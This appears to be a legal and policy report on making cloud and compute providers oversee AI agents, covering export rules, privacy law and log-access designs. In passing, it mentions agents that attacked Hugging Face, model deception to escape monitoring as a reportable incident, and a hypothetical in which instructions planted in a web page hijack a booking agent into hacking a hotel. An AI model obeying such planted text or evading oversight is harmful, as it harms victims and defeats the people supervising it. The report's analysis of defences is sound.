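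A small data centre can't devote itself to one Chinese customer without a licence. BIS holds that an older rule already requires one when a company from a listed country is the data centre's main remote user, with more than half of its total compute. To avoid triggering either rule, the customer has to share the data centre with others, as companies that rent a few hundred chips normally do.

A company could also spread its chips across several buildings. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, meaning facilities that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of five unconnected operators might stay below the threshold at every one. It would have to connect the sites to train a model on all 3,500 chips, which could make them linked, but it could run separate agents at each site without connecting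 them.

### How the rule treats agents

BIS mainly wants to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but its rule leaves room to address running those models too. The rule refers to compute that companies can use for "training or running" advanced models, and it gives cyber-espionage and disinformation as examples of the danger. Agents could do both without further training.

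According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the rule also covers a data centre that knows its customer is training models for a company from a listed country, or merely providing models to one. Suppose a Singapore start-up with no Chinese owner rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and uses them only to run booking agents for a travel company in Shanghai. The data centre would probably need a licence if it knew about the arrangement, even though the start-up trains no models.

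TPP is an awkward measure for a service like this if the start-up also has other customers. It describes what a chip can do, which suits a customer that rents whole servers, but in a managed model service the same chips may work for hundreds of customers within a second. A Shanghai company that sends one request a day to a service with 1,000 H100s is over the threshold if every customer has "access" to the whole pool. If each customer counts only for its share of the work, that company is far below the threshold, and so are many companies with busy agents. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises operators to document their method, and adds that the rule is unclear on whether they must add up the access of separate restricted customers.

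The one exception based on what the software does is for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks, filters or suggests products or content. It needs no licence as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. BIS excludes anything that generates new content, so a system that suggests a hotel would qualify, but an agent that also writes to the hotel and makes the booking would not. To check which one a customer is running on rented machines, the data centre would need to tell one kind of inference from another, and the experiments on workload classification suggest that it probably could not do so cheaply.

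The exception depends on the type of system, so it doesn't separate harmful agents from harmless ones. A Chinese retailer may need a licence for 5,000 customer-service agents, but an American fraudster with the same number doesn't need one. The rule also wouldn't have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents belonged to an American company.

### Doubts about BIS's authority

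BIS bases its export rules on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but lawyers doubt that the statute covers everything in the November rule. As evidence, WilmerHale points out that BIS had long told companies its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and that it had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers.

That bill would extend the 2018 statute to foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. The bill would give BIS clearer authority to write rules, so its effect on agents would depend on the thresholds and exceptions BIS chose. It has had some support from both parties but had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about the rule in November.

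BIS also claims that its 2023 controls already covered some of these rentals, and it has told cloud companies that broke those controls to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". A company that relied on the agency's published advice has good reason to object.

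These doubts would be greater for a duty about agents in general. BIS can at least argue that Chinese companies' use of American chips threatens national security. It would have more trouble making that case about a German retailer's agents, so a general duty would probably need a new law.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would create a new duty for companies that send advanced AI chips abroad. The Commerce Department would have to require a mechanism for either tracking the chips' location or monitoring inventory. Location tracking could use the signal-delay method, which can be done in software. Inventory monitoring would presumably require customers to prove regularly that they still have the chips they bought. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence could perhaps serve either purpose.

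The version that senators introduced in May 2025 gave the department 180 days after enactment to impose the requirement. It would also have required companies holding an export licence to report credible evidence that a chip had left its permitted location or been tampered with. If Congress kept this deadline and the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the requirement would begin around the end of June 2027.

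The chip bill was not yet law in early December. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had been the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed to go into the annual defence act. Negotiators had not yet released the final defence package or brought it to a vote. The bill's prospects are good because Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but a year earlier Nvidia led a successful campaign to strip a different chip bill from the package.

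The same package was to include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It also contains provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centres. If Congress passes those provisions, BIS may get some of the authority that lawyers say it lacks.

The Chip Security Act's duty would apply when a chip is exported, regardless of who later uses it or what it runs. This would help the authorities find smuggled hardware, including any that runs unsupervised agents, but it would do nothing about agents running on chips that are where they should be.

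### Laws aimed at developers

The EU AI Act places duties on companies that develop, import, distribute or use AI systems, and on developers of general-purpose models. A company that only rents out servers does none of these things, so it has none of these duties. It can take on duties as an AI provider by offering a model or a high-risk system under its own name, but not merely by owning the hardware.

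Developers of models with systemic risk must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A developer that rents its hardware would have to pass some of this duty on to the cloud company by contract. The duty protects the model from theft, but it doesn't require the cloud company to supervise what the model does.

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, does not require cluster operators to check identities. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. They must report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a model. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring also counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

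New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also regulates large developers and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Under California's law, unlike export rules, a model's own behaviour can create a duty. That duty falls on the developer, which makes sense for a company like OpenAI because it has the most information. But the developer of an open-weight model may not know that somebody's agent has got out of control on a rented server. The law doesn't require the cloud company to report the incident, even if the victim has told it about the agent.

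### The case for extending these duties to agents

The November rule makes some new duties easier to add. A foreign data centre that wants advanced American chips now has to show how it checks its customers, and it has to screen all of them to find those with Chinese owners. Asking large customers whether they run agents, and whom to contact if one misbehaves, would add little work. Chan and colleagues want providers to go further and have large customers prove that they use identifiers, monitoring or logs.

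Attaching a duty to chips also makes sense if lawmakers worry that customers will move to foreign providers. A national law on cloud services applies only within that country, and a customer could copy an open-weight model to a foreign competitor in minutes. An export rule continues to apply to American chips after they are delivered abroad. A customer could avoid it only by using other chips, buying its own hardware, or finding a provider that ignores the rule. Other chips are scarce at a large scale, given that Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

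The July incident is a reason for duties that don't depend on size. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents four days after Hugging Face announced it. A duty to quickly preserve and hand over logs, including those from the machine Modal hosted, after a credible complaint might have shortened that delay.

Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and Egan and Heim took identity checks from banking. The comparison with banks fits managed model services, where the provider can see that an agent has tried to move money or scan a network. It fits companies that rent out machines less well. They can answer questions about a customer, but a duty to report suspicious conduct would require them to read data they have promised not to read.

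### Cost, thresholds and displacement

Checking ownership costs small providers proportionally more than large ones. A large cloud company can spread the cost of lawyers and software over millions of customers, while a small provider with 1,000 chips has to understand the same rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to amend their contracts so that customers disclose who their own customers are. If rules on AI agents imposed similar duties, some small providers might stop renting to start-ups that can't answer quickly. More of the market would then go to the hyperscalers, which already dominate it.

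No threshold in TPP works well for agents. An eight-chip H100 server has a TPP of about 127,000, so a rule that caught ten agents on such a server would need a threshold about 94 times lower than the present 12 million. That lower threshold would also cover ordinary companies that rent one server to run a chatbot or process medical images. The present threshold would catch only customers with enough compute for a thousand agents or more, and most of those are probably well-known businesses.

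Counting agents directly would fit the purpose better, but lawmakers would first have to decide whether to count sessions or subagents. A customer could also merge sessions to get under a limit. On rented machines, the provider would have to rely on the customer's count.

Displacement is also a more serious problem with small groups of agents than with large fleets. A company that needs 100,000 chips has few alternatives, but someone who needs eight can buy them second-hand or use gaming cards at home. A strict duty would give harmful users a reason to leave the providers that keep the best records, and most of the burden would fall on honest users.

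A duty to respond to complaints avoids some of these problems. It needs no threshold, and it costs a provider little until somebody complains. The provider wouldn't have to detect agents, since the victim would supply the evidence. The duty still wouldn't cover agents on private hardware. A business could also falsely accuse a competitor's agents of an attack to get them shut down during a busy week, so the law would have to specify what evidence is enough and who pays when a complaint is false.

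## Privacy, constitutional and jurisdictional limits

In the United States, the Constitution may forbid a law that makes cloud companies search their customers' data for suspicious agents. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a Harvard Journal of Law & Technology article written by a Stanford law student, examines how far such a law could go. The article discusses training runs, but most of its argument also applies to agents because it depends on what kind of data the government demands.

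### When a provider's report becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. Police who search for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant from a judge. For compelled access through a compute provider to count as a search, Lu's argument needs four premises:

1. The provider acts for the government and not for its own reasons.
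2. The customer expects privacy, and the expectation is reasonable.
3. The customer hasn't given up that privacy by sharing the data with the provider.
4. The customer hasn't consented to the search in the terms of service.

Courts have worked out the first premise mostly in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online platforms to report such images that they find, but not to look for them. A federal appeals court therefore held in 2020 that Google was not a government agent when it chose to scan its customers' files. By the same reasoning, a cloud company could report an agent that it already knows is attacking someone without becoming a government agent, but this would be harder to argue if a new law made it inspect every customer's machines. Lu finds no public sign that the big cloud companies examine the models their customers train, so they could hardly claim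 to have their own reasons to start.

Appeals courts are split two to two on whether police may open a file without a warrant when software has flagged it but no employee has looked at it. A provider that handles millions of agent requests a day would have to rely on software to monitor nearly all of them.

On the second premise, Lu compares encrypted data to a locked briefcase. Orin Kerr, a law professor, argued in 2001 that encryption is closer to writing in a foreign language, which has never prevented the police from translating a letter. Kerr's critics answer that a good key can't be guessed, whereas anyone can learn a language. Lu's view is more convincing for trusted execution environments, because a customer who uses one has paid to keep the provider out.

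The third premise is the main obstacle because of the third-party doctrine. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* traces the doctrine to a 1976 case, in which the Supreme Court held that a bank's customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the bank's records. Three years later the Court said the same of the phone numbers a person dials. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to extend the doctrine to a week of phone location records, because they revealed far more than a list of numbers and nobody who carries a phone can avoid creating them. Lu concludes that encrypted content keeps its protection but usage records probably have none.

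The courts are also divided on consent. One found that a customer of Microsoft's storage service had agreed to scanning by accepting the terms. Another held that an email customer kept his privacy even though the terms let the provider look at his email. The terms of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud don't say that the companies will monitor content for the police, so Lu doubts that customers have consented to this.

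### What *Chatrie* added

In June 2026, the Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* strengthened Lu's third premise. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had obtained a warrant requiring Google to produce location data for every phone near the bank. Google first supplied anonymous data on 19 users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three, including Okello Chatrie. The government argued that two hours of data were too little to count as a search and that Chatrie had voluntarily shared the data with Google. The Court rejected both arguments, six to three.

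The Court also compared the location data to emails, documents and calendars, which people regard as their own even when Google stores them. That comparison is not the holding, but an agent's log of messages and bookings closely resembles those records. Paul, Weiss took the broad view of the decision in the title *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result but not the reasoning, asked whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial".

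Still, *Chatrie* concerns phone users and relies on the fact that modern life is hard to manage without a phone. A company that rents 700 accelerators, by contrast, has made an ordinary commercial choice. Some state courts also take a narrower view of digital privacy. William Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz*, in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Kurtz* was decided before *Chatrie* and may no longer hold.

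Foreign customers may have no Fourth Amendment claim. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the amendment didn't protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico. This weakens Lu's argument in the cases that matter most to the US government, because the 2024 proposal on identity checks and the current export rules both target foreign customers.

### Forced decryption as forced speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually let the government require a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information if doing so isn't too burdensome. Lu expects requirements to report computing time and customers' names to pass this test. She is more doubtful about a duty to report models that could help with cyberattacks, because the provider would have to make a judgement that might well be wrong. A duty to report "dangerous agents" would have the same problem.

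If the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider can't comply with a demand for content unless it builds a way in. Lu argues that forcing it to do so would be compelled speech, because courts have treated some computer code as expression and a company that has promised its customers privacy would have to write code that contradicts the promise. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn measure. Lu thinks a back door into every customer's data would fail that test because only a fraction of the data could concern dangerous models, and because people with bad intentions could add their own encryption.

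Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to get into a gunman's iPhone. The FBI found another way in, so the court never settled the question.

The First Amendment argument is the weakest part of Lu's case. Courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that only performs a function, and a decryption tool that no outsider will read looks functional. The rulings Lu relies on involved academics who wanted to publish encryption code. A legislature could also avoid the problem by forbidding providers to rent confidential machines to certain customers, which wouldn't require anyone to write code. The Fourth Amendment gives agents' logs stronger protection.

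### Three requests to a provider

For billing, a cloud company records how many chip-hours each customer uses, much as a phone company keeps a list of dialled numbers. Under Lu's analysis, a government demand for this figure is probably not a search, and the figure is a plain fact that the government can require the company to disclose. But the figure doesn't show whether the customer ran agents.

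If the official asks for the pattern of the customer's network traffic, the answer is less certain. Several appeals courts have held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in IP addresses, reasoning that an address conveys nothing of substance. But a month of connections from a server running one woman's personal assistant might include a fertility clinic, a divorce lawyer and a recruitment site. An agent that contacts a website every minute leaves 1,440 entries a day, about twice the number of times Google's location data recorded a phone's position.

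The same list from a server that works for ten thousand travellers would reveal little about any of them. But a rule that required a warrant only for the personal assistant would be hard to apply, because the official can't know in advance which kind of server it is. The Supreme Court said in *Chatrie* that what a search finds doesn't make it lawful or unlawful, so a careful investigator would get a warrant.

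Investigators already tend to get a warrant for the full logs of a customer's agents. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, describes a federal warrant to OpenAI for the account behind a particular ChatGPT conversation, and another to xAI for a suspect's prompts to its chatbot Grok. OpenAI's policy is to disclose content only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI's policy is looser and also mentions subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval in advance.

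All of these requests start with a known customer or conversation. After an attack by unknown agents, the provider has to search everybody's records to find out which customers' machines contacted the victim. This is called a reverse search, and the search of phones near the bank was one. Google received 982 warrants of that type in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Pfefferkorn warns AI companies against letting reverse searches of prompts multiply in the same way. OpenAI found the account it was looking for from a prompt and a reply, so it could presumably list every account that had entered a given prompt.

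### Why an agent's log reveals so much

In *Chatrie*, the government argued that a single stop at a doctor's office doesn't show the reason for the visit. An agent's log probably would, because the agent may need the user's symptoms, insurance number and free hours to book the appointment. It may also need to know to keep the reminder off a calendar the user shares with a spouse. People give an agent this kind of background so that it won't have to keep asking.

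The log may also contain the options the agent rejected and the reasons it wrote down. Pfefferkorn notes that as a model remembers more, it becomes more useful, but the company's record of the user's life also becomes more complete. That record includes other people who never agreed to the company's terms of service, such as a friend whose email the agent summarised.

A log can also be misleading, because an agent's actions aren't always what its user intended, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. If a customer's agent did something similar on a rented server, an investigator reading the log might mistake the agent's plan for the customer's. The log would then be unfair to the customer as well as intrusive.

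### What American providers may disclose voluntarily

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what a provider that discovers a harmful agent can disclose without waiting for a court. The act is part of the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, which bars companies that carry messages for the public, or that store or process data for the public, from revealing the contents of customers' communications. Companies that rent out machines are in the second group. Pfefferkorn argues that the act also covers managed models, and that both prompts and answers count as contents.

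The act has several exceptions. A provider may disclose contents:

- with the customer's consent;
- where this is necessary to run the service or to protect the provider's own rights or property;
- to the police, if it came across the contents inadvertently and they seem to concern a crime;
- to a government body, if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury;
- to a foreign government that has a suitable agreement with the United States.

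These exceptions aren't very well suited to supervising agents. A provider that deliberately scans logs for bad behaviour can't easily claim to have found it inadvertently, and an agent that steals data or money usually doesn't put anyone's life at risk. In an attack like the one in July, an infrastructure company such as Modal could disclose contents to protect its own platform, or ask its customer for permission, but the act gives it no general right to send those contents to the victim.

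The rules for other records, such as names and connection times, are looser. The act restricts when a provider may give these records to government bodies, but it does not restrict giving them to private companies. A provider could therefore tell a company which account was used to attack it, unless a contract or another law forbade this. The act's ban on unauthorised access also does not stop a provider from looking at what its own service stores, so customers are protected mainly by the provider's promise to them.

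The act also has gaps. It covers only services offered to the public, so it doesn't protect the logs of agents that a developer runs internally. Its rule for stored data applies when the provider may use the contents only for storage or processing. A managed service whose terms let it use customers' prompts for other purposes might fall outside that rule.

### Monitoring and data protection in the EU

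Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits imposing a general duty on intermediary services to monitor the information they carry or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. The act lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, so the ban covers companies that rent out servers. A member state couldn't order them all to search their customers' machines for harmful agents. An order to run a workload classifier on every customer might also break the rule if its purpose was to find illegal activity. A duty to report chip-hours probably wouldn't, because that figure is the provider's own data rather than information the customer stored.

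The ban allows narrower measures. Providers may investigate voluntarily, and authorities may order them to act on particular content. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice, applying an older version of the rule, allowed a national court to make Facebook remove posts equivalent to one already found unlawful. A hosting company must also tell the authorities when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A cloud company that learns of an agent planning an assault would have to report it, but this duty doesn't cover an agent that only steals data.

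The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when data concern an identifiable person. On rented machines, the customer normally decides why and how to use the data, and the cloud company is a "processor" that may act only on the customer's instructions unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If the company read agents' logs for its own purposes, it would take on the same duties as the customer and need its own legal basis. It would also have to collect only the data it needed and delete them when the purpose ended. Logs that mention someone's health or religion need a further justification.

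| EU rule | Rented machines | Managed model services |
|---|---|---|
| No general duty to monitor | Applies, because renting out servers is a form of hosting | Uncertain, because the service writes new text as well as storing the customer's |
| Duty to report suspected threats to life or safety | Applies once the provider is aware of them | Uncertain for the same reason |
| Data protection | Applies to personal data; the provider usually follows the customer's instructions | Applies to personal data; a provider that keeps logs for its own purposes has more duties |

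A law could require providers to keep records of agents, but the EU's Court of Justice would examine it closely. In 2014 the court struck down a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep everyone's traffic data for six months to two years. A rule that made cloud companies log all agents' connections, whoever the customer was, would look much like that directive.

### Ways to reveal less

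The simplest remedy is aggregation, in which providers would report totals, such as how many customers rent more than 1,000 chips, instead of individual records. Totals are enough for statistics and for detecting growth in use, but not for finding one harmful agent. If a small country has only one customer of that size, the total also describes that customer alone. Lu recommends limiting reports to objective measures of use, and accepts that regulators will learn less about the risks they care about.

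With access on request, the logs stay where they are until an investigator shows a reason to see them. Google's procedure for phone data could serve as a model. A provider would first list, without names, the accounts that had contacted the victim during the attack. It would then give details for the few that looked suspicious, and finally identify one or two. Justice Jackson pointed out in a separate opinion in *Chatrie* that the police initially wanted the extra data and the identities for all 19 phones, and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. Her criticism suggests improving the procedure by having a judge approve each stage.

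Access on request also fails if nobody has kept the data. Google moved location data onto users' phones in 2025 and says it can no longer answer such requests. Cloud companies that agree to retain nothing likewise have no stored customer data to hand over.

Under independent custody, a separate organisation would hold the logs, or half of the key needed to read them. Neither the provider nor the police could then read the logs on their own. This would help most where the provider competes with its customer. But a store of many companies' logs would attract thieves, and the custodian would need legal duties at least as strict as the provider's. The Stored Communications Act might not cover the custodian, because it wouldn't be offering a service to the public.

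Attested reports reveal the least. Software inside a trusted execution environment would check the log against a rule and sign only the result, for example that 40 agents ran and none made a payment above 10,000 euros. Lu expects courts to view this kind of oversight more favorably because the provider wouldn't have to read its customers' data. But the report covers only what someone thought to check beforehand, so it wouldn't help much after an unfamiliar kind of attack.

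It is also unclear whether such a report would avoid the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court held in 2005 that having a dog sniff a car for drugs during a traffic stop was not a search, because the sniff could reveal only contraband. For the same reason, running a program that reports only crimes might not be a search. But *Chatrie* repeats an older principle that the amendment applies regardless of the quality or quantity of the information. A program that reads everyone's private logs to produce one line of output would be a hard case.

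### One attack, three countries

Suppose a travel company in São Paulo rents servers from an American cloud company, which places the work in its Dublin data centre. The travel company runs booking agents on an open-weight model. Instructions planted in a web page hijack one of the agents, which then breaks into the computer systems of a hotel chain in Texas.

The FBI gets a warrant for the agent's logs. Under a 2018 amendment to the Stored Communications Act, an American provider must hand over data it controls, even if stored abroad. The Brazilian company probably can't object under the Fourth Amendment. But the logs contain travellers' names, and the provider processes them in Ireland, so the GDPR probably applies. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although other grounds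 may still permit the transfer. If no other ground applies either, the provider must choose between disobeying an American court and risking a European fine. Congress acknowledged this kind of conflict in the U.S. Code's notes to the 2018 law.

The FBI could ask the Irish authorities for help under a treaty, which avoids the conflict but can take months. In the meantime, the FBI can order the provider to preserve what it has. If the Brazilian police want the same logs, the American provider can't send them the contents unless Brazil has a suitable agreement with the United States or another exception applies. If the travel company used a trusted execution environment, the provider has nothing readable to hand over, so both investigations depend on the company in São Paulo.

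Stopping the agent is much easier than investigating it, because the provider can suspend the account under its contract within minutes, without moving personal data across a border. Microsoft, for example, cut off the Israeli ministry while the data were in the Netherlands. International law on disclosure therefore delays the investigation far more than the shutdown. As a result, the provider could shut down the wrong customer because the evidence that would have cleared it is held in another country.

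### Who would watch the agents

Any oversight through compute providers would let a few companies see much of what businesses and individuals do. If agents take over more shopping, hiring and correspondence, more of those activities will pass through the largest cloud providers' data centres. A government that wanted to track its critics would then need to pressure fewer firms. Pfefferkorn expects the major AI companies to become very powerful holders of evidence, and their policies already determine how much the police can learn.

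Several of these companies also have a financial interest in which AI companies succeed. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic, and all three sell models of their own. If a start-up's shopping agent ran on Amazon's servers and recommended products from other shops, Amazon could see in the agent's logs which offers persuade customers to buy elsewhere. A provider could also investigate complaints about a competitor's agents within an hour and leave complaints about its own for a week. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the delay was due to favouritism or a backlog.

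Supporters of provider oversight can reply that the companies already have these powers. AWS's terms forbid illegal and harmful uses and allow it to investigate suspected violations, as Lu notes, and Microsoft cut off a ministry without any new law. A statute could limit these powers, which are now governed only by contracts that the providers write.

The reply is persuasive about suspension but less so about observation, because cloud providers don't normally look at what their customers run. Requiring them to look would create a new ability to monitor customers, and it would be hard to stop the government from later using it for other purposes.

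A law could allow providers to act on complaints while forbidding them to inspect content routinely. It could also separate the staff who handle complaints from those who sell models, and ban commercial use of what the complaint staff learn. Suspended customers would need to be told why and be able to appeal to someone independent. The EU already requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms. *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) finds that the US government's AI framework urges Congress to stop officials from pressing AI platforms to restrict political speech, but sets no rules for the government's own reverse searches.
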